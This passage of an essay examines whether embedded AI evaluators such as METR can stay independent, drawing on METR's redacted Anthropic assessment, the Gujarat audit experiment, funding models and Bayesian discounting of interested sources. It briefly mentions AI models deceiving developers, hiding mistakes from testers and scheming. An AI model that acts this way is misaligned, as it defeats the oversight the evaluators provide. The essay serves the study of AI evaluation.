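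Korbak knows better than most outsiders what evaluators need from OpenAI. He also has reason to resent the company for dismissing him, so the published terms are better evidence than his view of its motives. His dismissal shows how vulnerable an employee who helps evaluators is, though it doesn't show that OpenAI punished him for helping them. Embedded evaluators rely on employees to explain what the data mean, and those employees depend on the company even more than the evaluators do. The AI Evaluator Forum's letter asks companies not to retaliate against evaluators, but evaluators also need companies to protect the employees who talk to them.

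### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's work at Anthropic is the best available test of whether an evaluator inside a company will publish findings the company dislikes. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), between 12 August and 29 October METR staff interviewed Anthropic employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens, which METR mostly used to analyse data.

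The main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks into one scale. METR estimated that since October 2025 the score had grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate was 1.4. METR said this figure might be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models.

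METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. If Anthropic's progress has doubled in speed, then by that guess, without AI's help it would have been about 1.2 times as fast as before.

The headline finding, that AI is speeding up AI research, is a weak test of METR's independence because Anthropic had little reason to object to it. White (2026), Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, wrote to a British parliamentary committee that the company broadly agrees with the report. The letter also links the accelerating pace of AI to the call by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, for companies to slow down together, and the finding supports his argument.

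Other parts of METR's work were less flattering to Anthropic. In August Anthropic wrote publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version of the same report, where Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate more likely to be too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two". The criticism is mild, since Anthropic's statement was literally true, but METR could make it only because it had read the private report, and Anthropic let it stand.

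METR also reported that Anthropic had dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between safety and making models more capable. Anthropic did this halfway through the assessment, before METR had reached any conclusion. A company can avoid an unwelcome finding this way, and no rule about redaction would prevent it. Anthropic may have had an innocent reason. Still, METR's right to describe limits on its access mattered more here than its right to publish conclusions, because it let readers learn that the check didn't happen.

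The redactions are harder to judge. METR wrote that Anthropic had removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, including key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could speed up other AI developers. That is plausible, since rivals would like to know which methods work, and anyone who fears a race should want fewer companies to know. But Anthropic would give the same reason if it wanted to hide something embarrassing. METR added that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that Anthropic's own researchers were uncertain how to put it together, so even people who could see everything might have reached a different estimate.

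Liam Byrne, the chair of the British committee, wrote to Anthropic on 27 November about the redactions. On 4 December White refused to give the committee the unredacted report and accepted that the redactions make it "hard for others to verify METR's work". Anthropic could reasonably worry about a leak from a committee of politicians, but a few experts bound to secrecy, such as staff of the UK's AI Security Institute, could read the report at much less risk and say whether they agreed with METR.

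As far as outsiders can tell, METR acted independently. It criticised the redactions while acknowledging that doing so could affect its future access, and it disclosed that a team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic. METR gave readers an honest account of its conclusion, but they can't check it.

The terms could improve without more access. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR wrote private reports for four companies, each of which approved the non-public information that METR could disclose. Approval is stricter than redaction, because a fact stays secret until the company agrees to release it. But METR designed the exercise to be repeated regularly and to cover several companies at once. If a company dropped out while its rivals stayed in, its absence would be obvious, which makes it harder to punish METR for a harsh report by withdrawing.

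### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

METR and Transluce take no fee for these assessments, but Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic will pay the consulting firm Accenture to embed evaluators. Anthropic said in the same announcement that pooled or government funding would be better. Accenture is large enough to easily survive losing one client, but the people who run the Anthropic account might be more worried about losing it.

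The best evidence that such arrangements matter comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where the law requires many industrial plants to have a pollution audit by an outside firm. Each plant used to choose and pay its own auditor. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state regulator for two years and randomly put 233 of 473 plants under new rules:

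1. The plant no longer chose its auditor. The researchers assigned one at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee, which was well above the usual price.
3. Independent engineers went back to some of the plants and repeated the measurements.
4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for particles in the air, but the engineers' measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the false readings fell just below the limit, which suggests that the auditors had made them up or adjusted them.

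The new rules made auditors about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. Of 100 plants under the old rules, 59 would break the particle limit and auditors would miss about 52 of them. If the 80% figure applied equally to particles, they would miss about ten under the new rules. The plants responded by cutting their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations, and most of the reduction came from the worst polluters. The same auditing firms reported more honestly under the new rules than under the old ones, so the improvement wasn't only due to bringing in better firms.

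The experiment can't show which of the changes mattered most, because every plant in the new system got all of them. The higher fee may have helped, since an auditor who earns too little to do the measurements has an extra reason to invent them.

The comparison with AI is useful but limited. Two engineers can measure the same chimney and get nearly the same number, but two honest evaluators can disagree about whether a model would deceive its developers. Gujarat also had many auditors to choose from, while few organisations can test a frontier model, and a random draw among them might assign an expert on biological weapons to study deception. Finally, the auditors in Gujarat were dishonest on a large scale, which nobody has shown of any AI evaluator.

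The repeated measurements would be the easiest part to copy. OpenAI's four assessors mostly study different things, so they won't catch each other's mistakes. If Apollo repeated a small, randomly chosen part of METR's work on the same training run, both would know that somebody might check their work. Apollo would need to see the same unredacted material, which is a small extra burden for the company once it has given both of them access.

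### Ways to separate payment from judgement

Several proposals would change who pays the evaluator, who picks it, or whether the company can refuse.

| Arrangement | Who pays | Who picks the evaluator | Can the company refuse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | METR's donors | METR and Anthropic, by agreement | Yes |
| Accenture at Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic | Yes |
| Voluntary industry fund | Companies together | Whoever runs the fund | Yes |
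| Compulsory levy | Companies, by law | The law or a public body decides | Yes, unless the law also requires audits |
| Federal clearinghouse | Companies, through the clearinghouse | The clearinghouse | Yes, because companies opt in |
| Mandatory audit alone | Usually the company | Usually the company | No |
| Gujarat's experimental rules | A central fund | A random draw | No |

A levy would charge every frontier company a set amount, perhaps a small share of its revenue, and use the money to pay evaluators. Unlike a voluntary fund, it would continue even if the whole industry disliked a report. It would help Apollo, which charges the companies it evaluates, more than METR, which doesn't. It would also give METR an alternative to donors who worry about AI, although METR might then have to please whoever distributed the money.

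The Federation of American Scientists proposes a clearinghouse through which the government would assign auditors to companies. An auditor would then have no reason to flatter a company in the hope of another contract. But participation is voluntary, so a company that expected a bad result could stay out, and one that disliked its first audit could leave. The companies that joined would tend to be those that expected the best results.

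Mandatory audits would prevent companies from opting out of evaluation. According to CalMatters' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026), California and dozens of countries want them. An audit law could also guarantee access, so evaluators wouldn't depend on companies to invite them back. But Gujarat already had mandatory audits before the experiment, and its auditors missed most of the violations. An AI audit law could fail in the same way if it let companies choose and pay their auditors. It might even make things worse, because firms that cared less about their reputation than METR does would compete for the work, and lenient auditors would win more clients.

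An evaluator would be most independent if it had a legal right of access, were assigned by a public body and funded by a levy, and had a second evaluator repeat part of its work. But a government that assigns evaluators can favour its friends or go easy on a company it needs for defence, and a legal definition of an audit may be outdated by the time a new kind of model appears. There are also few evaluators to assign, and most of them are small nonprofits.

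Companies could adopt parts of this before any law requires them to. Anthropic and OpenAI could let someone else choose among several qualified evaluators for each job, and promise access for a fixed number of years whatever the reports conclude. A company that wanted to show it wasn't buying a favorable verdict would lose little by agreeing, since it already says it wants independent evaluators. A three-year promise to METR would also have made it less risky for METR to complain about the redactions in November.

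## How far to discount a claim from an interested source

Rules that guarantee access for evaluators will take time, if they come at all. Meanwhile, readers have to judge reports by people who depend on an AI company or on donors worried about AI. Ignoring them all would leave very little to read, but the sponsorship effect in medicine is a good reason not to trust them completely. Probability theory can help readers decide how much weight to give these reports.

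### Why a motive doesn't refute a claim

The genetic fallacy is the mistake of judging whether a claim is true only by its source. David Sacks's being a venture capitalist doesn't show that he is wrong about Anthropic, nor does Coefficient Giving's funding of much of the research that warns about AI show that AI is safe. People can attack motives in any dispute, even when the evidence is overwhelming. *The effect of ad hominem attacks on the evaluation of claims* (Barnes, Johnston and colleagues, 2018) cites a finding that 91% of anti-vaccine websites say conflicts of interest are rife in medicine.

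Barnes and colleagues also point out that a scientist's motives can be relevant to a claim, in which case it isn't a fallacy to mention them. Motives are more relevant when the reader has to take more on trust. Suppose an Anthropic employee publishes a prompt that makes an OpenAI model lie. Anyone can try the prompt, so it hardly matters who pays the employee. If the employee reports that a friend at OpenAI saw the model lie, readers have only the employee's word for it, and the employer matters a lot. Philosophers call this evidence testimony. METR's November assessment of Anthropic is partly testimony because of the redactions.

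### The likelihood ratio

A likelihood ratio measures how strongly evidence supports a claim. It is the chance of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, divided by the chance of seeing it if the claim is false. Multiplying the prior odds that the claim is true by this ratio gives the updated odds.

Suppose an independent evaluator tests 100 new models, of which 20 are dangerous and 80 are safe. It calls a safe model safe 95% of the time and a dangerous one safe 10% of the time, so it calls 76 of the safe models and two of the dangerous ones safe. A reader who sees a "safe" report can lower their estimate of the chance of danger from 20% to 2 in 78, or about 2.6%. The likelihood ratio gives the same answer. The odds of safety start at 4 to 1, and multiplying them by the ratio, 0.95 ÷ 0.10 = 9.5, gives 38 to 1.

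Now suppose the evaluator depends on the company and calls dangerous models safe 50% of the time. It still calls 76 of the safe models safe, but it also calls 10 of the dangerous ones safe. After a "safe" report, the chance that a model is dangerous is 10 in 86, or about 11.6%.

The dependent evaluator's warnings lose much less of their value as evidence than its "safe" reports do. The independent evaluator warns about 18 dangerous models and four safe ones, so its warning raises the chance of danger to 18 in 22, or about 82%. The dependent evaluator warns about ten dangerous models and four safe ones, so its warning raises the chance to 10 in 14, or about 71%. Dependence on the company cuts the likelihood ratio for a "safe" report from 9.5 to 1.9, but cuts the ratio for a warning only from 18 to 10. However, it also leaves eight more dangerous models without a warning.

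The effect is reversed for a source paid to warn. Suppose it assesses 20 dangerous models and 80 safe ones. If it misses only 10% of the dangerous models but calls half of the safe ones dangerous, it issues 58 warnings, of which 40 are false.

| Chance that the model is dangerous (20% before the report) | After a "safe" report | After a "dangerous" report |
|---|---|---|
| Independent evaluator | 2.6% | 82% |
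| Evaluator that depends on the company | 11.6% | 71% |
| Source paid to warn | 4.8% | 31% |

A motive can make a report less informative without making its claim false. If an evaluator would call every model safe, its report that a model is safe has a likelihood ratio of 1, and a reader who put the chance of danger at 20% beforehand has no reason to change that estimate. Someone who concludes from the evaluator's motive that the model must be dangerous commits the genetic fallacy.

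The 50% in the example is invented, and the result depends heavily on it. If dependence multiplied the rate of missed dangers by 1.27, as company funding does the rate of favourable results in drug studies, the evaluator would miss 12.7% of dangerous models. A "safe" report would then cut the chance of danger to 3.2%, almost as low as with an independent evaluator. The pollution auditors in Gujarat missed about 88% of the plants that broke the limit on particles. At that rate, a "safe" report would only cut the chance of danger from 20% to about 19%.

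Nobody appears to have measured this rate for AI evaluators. Their published criticism of the companies suggests that they are much better than the Gujarat auditors, but it doesn't show how many dangers they miss. Until someone tests that, either a large or a small discount could be reasonable.

### Statements against interest

A statement against interest is one that could harm the person who makes it. American courts usually exclude hearsay, but they make an exception for some of these statements because people rarely say such things unless they believe them.

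The example above may understate how convincing a statement against a source's own interest can be. It assumes that both evaluators call a safe model dangerous 5% of the time. But an evaluator that is afraid of annoying a company would probably check a warning very carefully before publishing it. If its false alarm rate fell to 1%, its warning would raise the chance of danger to about 93%, compared with 82% for the independent evaluator. The same reasoning applies when a source that is paid to warn of danger reports that a model is safe, against its donors' expectations.

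Many sources have interests on both sides, so it is hard to say which claims go against their interest. When METR agreed in November that the risk from Anthropic's July models had been low, this may have disappointed donors who worry about AI, but it suited Anthropic, which gives METR access.

People can also be sincere and wrong. In *Beware of vested interests*, Gierth and Bromme (2020) showed German participants a fictional debate about whether to ban chocolate milk in school canteens. A commentator cited a table of results about the milk's effect on memory, but the table contradicted the commentator's claim. Typically only 30% to 40% of people read such tables correctly. In one of the paper's examples, 98 of 147 patients recover on one drug and 63 of 84 on another. The first drug has more recoveries, but the second has a better recovery rate (75% compared with 67%).

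Participants read a data table more accurately when a chocolate milk lobbyist defended the product than when the lobbyist argued against it. Which side the commentator took made no such difference when the commentator was a university scientist or spoke for a public health insurer. People evidently checked the evidence when they suspected the commentator's motive. But the lobbyist who argued against chocolate milk had also misread the data, and fewer people noticed. Readers should believe that someone who argues against their own interest is sincere, but they should still check the numbers.

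### When a company warns about its own product

A warning from an AI company may benefit the company, even though it looks like a statement against interest because it may frighten customers away. Axios' *AI CEOs are scaring America* (2026) reports an NBC News poll of 1,000 voters in which only 26% viewed AI positively. The article also argues that warnings help companies raise money, because a technology that sounds powerful and dangerous seems to need the few companies that can build it safely. Warnings may also lead to rules that burden rivals, as critics who accuse Anthropic of regulatory capture suspect.

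A general warning is weak evidence because a company could have many motives for issuing it. Suppose a company would warn the public 60% of the time if its technology were dangerous and 40% of the time if it were safe, because the warning would impress investors either way. The likelihood ratio is only 1.5, so a reader who put the chance of danger at 20% would raise it to 27% after a warning. If warnings only cost the company sales, it would hardly ever issue a false one, and the ratio would be much higher.

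A warning is more informative if it would be useless as an advertisement. "AI could change civilisation" might attract investors, but "our model hid its mistakes from the people testing it" probably wouldn't. OpenAI's joint work with Apollo Research on scheming included a similar admission, although it hurt OpenAI less than it might have because it came with a promising remedy. The most convincing warnings come with a sacrifice, such as a delayed release. But investors may admire caution too, so even a sacrifice isn't always proof of sincerity.

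### Ten groups with one funder

When two independent evaluators both warn about a model, the reader can multiply their likelihood ratios. In the example, the first warning raises the chance of danger from 20% to 82%, and the second raises it to about 99%.

This works only if the evaluators' errors are independent. Suppose one donor likes a particular test for deception and funds ten groups that all use it. There is a 5% chance that the test is flawed in a way that makes every model look deceptive. Then there is at least a 5% chance that all ten groups will warn about a safe model. Even if all ten would certainly detect a dangerous model, the likelihood ratio for their combined warning can't exceed 1 ÷ 0.05 = 20. Their warning therefore can't raise the chance of danger above 83%, about what a single independent evaluator's warning achieves. Adding ninety more groups with the same test wouldn't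 raise this limit.

Nobody in this example is dishonest, and the error can spread beyond the groups the donor funds. In their paper on industry influence, Bak-Coleman and colleagues point out that new studies often copy the designs of older ones, so even a researcher with no company money could repeat a company's mistake.

A shared funder is only a clue that groups may share errors. Coefficient Giving could fund two laboratories that use completely different methods, and laboratories with different funders could still rely on the same flawed benchmark. Readers should first check whether the groups used the same data, tests and assumptions. This also applies to claims that models are safe, since five companies passing the same weak test provide little more reassurance than one.

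Critics' claims can be correlated too. The letter to RAND that the Senate Commerce Committee published relies partly on *Politico*'s reporting about donors, so it isn't independent evidence on those points.

### What people do when they learn who paid

Experiments have tested how much people discount research when they learn about its authors' interests. Most are about medicine, food or economics rather than AI.

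The most detailed is a survey experiment by Barrios, Lancieri and colleagues (2025), *The Conflict-of-Interest Discount in the Marketplace of Ideas*. Economists and a representative sample of Americans read descriptions of research findings and rated how much they believed them. They then learned about a randomly chosen conflict of interest and said how this changed their belief. On average, a conflict reduced trust by 28%, but the type of conflict made a big difference:

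| What people learned | Change in trust |
|---|---|
| The author received a $10,000 consulting fee | −37% |
| The author received a $1 million consulting fee | −44% |
| The finding fits the author's politics | −17% |
| The data are private | −20% |
| The data are private and the finding suits the company that supplied them | −27% |
| The company can review the results | −52% |
| The company gave up its right to review the paper | +12% |
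| The data are public | +4% |

Increasing the fee a hundredfold reduced trust by only seven more percentage points. Barrios and colleagues think this is because people are more inclined to suspect authors of unconsciously favouring a sponsor than of selling their conclusions. A company's right to review the results reduced trust more than a million-dollar payment did. If readers of AI evaluations react similarly, AI companies could gain a lot of credibility by giving up some control over publication.

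Barrios and colleagues also estimate that people value a conflicted paper 39% less than an otherwise identical one without a conflict. This is more than the 28% fall in trust because people already suspect that some papers are conflicted. If a paper without a conflict is worth 100 points, a conflicted one is worth 61. If 39% of papers are conflicted, as the researchers found for a leading economics journal, a reader who doesn't know which type a paper is should value it at about 85. Learning about the conflict cuts this to 61, a fall of 28%. The suspicion also hurts honest authors, whose papers start at 85 instead of 100. Only 2% of the economists believed that their colleagues disclose conflicts properly.

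The experts were more forgiving of conflicts of interest in their own field. When an expert witness in an antitrust case wrote about antitrust, economists who specialise in competition policy reduced their trust less than financial economists did, and the reverse was true when a financial consultant wrote about a trading strategy. AI safety researchers may be similarly lenient towards colleagues who take money from AI companies or from donors worried about AI.

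#### Conflicts and flawed data

Barnes and colleagues tested how much a conflict of interest reduces support for a scientific claim, compared with a flaw in the research. They gave 439 American students a series of claims, such as one that a chemical in a foot powder reduces the risk of some cancers. Some students then learned that the scientist had been a paid consultant for the manufacturer for over eight years. Others learned that the study had no control group. On a six-point scale, support fell by 0.59 points after students learned of a conflict and by 0.63 after they learned of a flaw. In a second sample of 199 American adults, support fell by 0.83 and 0.57 points respectively. The difference between the two effects was not statistically significant in either sample.

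That result is worrying because a study with no control group can't show that the powder works, whereas a study by a paid consultant might be excellent. People may treat the conflict of interest as a sign of flaws they can't see. That makes sense if they know nothing else about the study, but less sense if they could read it.

#### Companies and advocacy groups

Americans seem to discount companies more than advocacy groups. *Perceived conflict of interest in health science partnerships* reports two experiments in which people read about a planned study with randomly varied partners. In the first, 526 people read about a study of the health effects of trans fats, and in the second, 627 others read about one on genetically modified grain. Including the food company Kellogg's reduced the perceived fairness of the research by 0.92 points in the first experiment and 0.73 in the second, on a scale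 from 1 to 7. Including the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, raised it by 0.41 and 0.27 points. A university partner made no significant difference.

An advocacy group, like a company, can have a strong interest in what a study finds. People may be too trusting of research done in partnership with AI safety charities, even if they are right to be cautious about company research.

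#### When the critic has the conflict

People often fail to discount criticism from an interested source. In *The impacts of expertise, conflict, and scientific literacy on trust and belief*, van Antwerpen, Green and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments with short news articles in which one scientist made a claim and another disputed it. In some articles the critic had a vested interest, such as a job at a company that made weight loss pills.

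Among 105 students in Australia, average belief in a claim that a critic had attacked was 6.06 out of 10 when the critic had a vested interest and 5.67 when the critic had none. This small effect did not appear in an international online sample of 110 people or an Australian online sample of 105. The last group trusted the critic less when the critic had a conflict of interest (3.96 compared with 4.95), but they were no more likely to believe the claim. An interested critic can therefore cast doubt on a finding even if readers distrust the critic. This could help a company that disputes a safety report, or a campaigner who disputes a reassuring one.

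#### Evidence closer to AI

Studies differ on whether people discount claims from interested sources. Doctors in Kesselheim's experiment were less willing to prescribe drugs tested in company-funded trials, but in *The effects of industry funding and positive outcomes*, Dutch psychiatrists rated trials about equally credible with and without a funding disclosure. In an American study, Eom and Choy found that learning about scientists' financial motives made people less persuaded by a scientific consensus, while learning that scientists wanted to help others made no difference. Eom told ANU Reporter (2024) that company funding could lead people to associate AI research with industry interests, but the study didn't test this.

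*Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative* (Walter, Ophir and colleagues, 2025) reports a national survey in which Americans viewed AI scientists less favourably than climate scientists or scientists in general. The survey didn't test whether funding was the reason.

Zhang (2026) has collected data that address AI more directly. In April 2026, 635 Chinese adults each spent 40 seconds reading a social media post that warned of a risk from AI. Each post credited the warning to one of six sources, chosen at random, including scientists, governments and AI companies. Researchers could use the data to compare how credible people found the same warning when it came from a company or a scientist. However, the experiment did not vary who had paid for the research.

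*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) cites polling that found Americans prefer independent experts to both company self-assessment and direct government testing. It also cites research from several industries showing that audits make organisations' claims seem more credible. But an audit can also make a false claim seem more credible, and an evaluator with a 50% miss rate would often do this.

### Claims that need less trust

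A source's interests matter least when readers can check the work. If a researcher publishes the prompts, the code and the model's answers, critics can repeat the test on any model that is open to the public. They still need to ask why the researcher chose that test, because the researcher could have run a hundred tests and published only the most alarming or reassuring one.

A preregistered study from an interested source should get some extra trust, because preregistration, which medical journals require for trials, makes it harder to change a study after seeing the results. In *The effect of preregistration on trust in empirical research findings*, Field, Wagenmakers and colleagues (2020) tested 209 academics and found no strong evidence either way on whether preregistration raised their trust. Bak-Coleman and colleagues warn that a technology company can still try out many designs in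 private and then register the one it knows will give the answer it wants. An outside evaluator who registers a test before getting access to the model can't do this.

The strictness of the method also matters. Barrios and colleagues combined medical reviews published from 1998 to 2023 and found that among observational studies, where researchers don't control who gets a treatment, the odds of a significant result were 22.4 times as high with industry sponsorship. The gap was much smaller for randomised trials. The 22.4 figure is large enough to treat with some caution, but the direction makes sense because researchers have more choices in an observational study. Similarly, an open-ended judgement about whether a model is dangerous leaves more room for a funder's influence than a fixed test with a clear pass mark.

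Replication by an opponent is especially convincing. *Taboos and Self-Censorship Among U.S. Psychology Professors* recommends adversarial collaboration, in which researchers who disagree work together to settle an empirical dispute. An AI company and one of its critics could agree on a test for deception, and on what each result would mean, before either ran it.

Two biased sources that agree can replace one independent source, provided that they are biased in opposite directions and don't both rely on the same faulty test. In the example, suppose the evaluator that depends on the company and the source paid to warn both call a model safe. The evaluator's report has a likelihood ratio of 1.9 in favour of safety. The other source's report has a ratio of 5, because that source calls half of the safe models safe but only a tenth of the dangerous ones. Multiplied together, the ratios give 9.5,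 the same as for a single independent evaluator. If both sources warn instead, their ratios of 10 and 1.8 in favour of danger multiply to 18, which also matches the independent evaluator.
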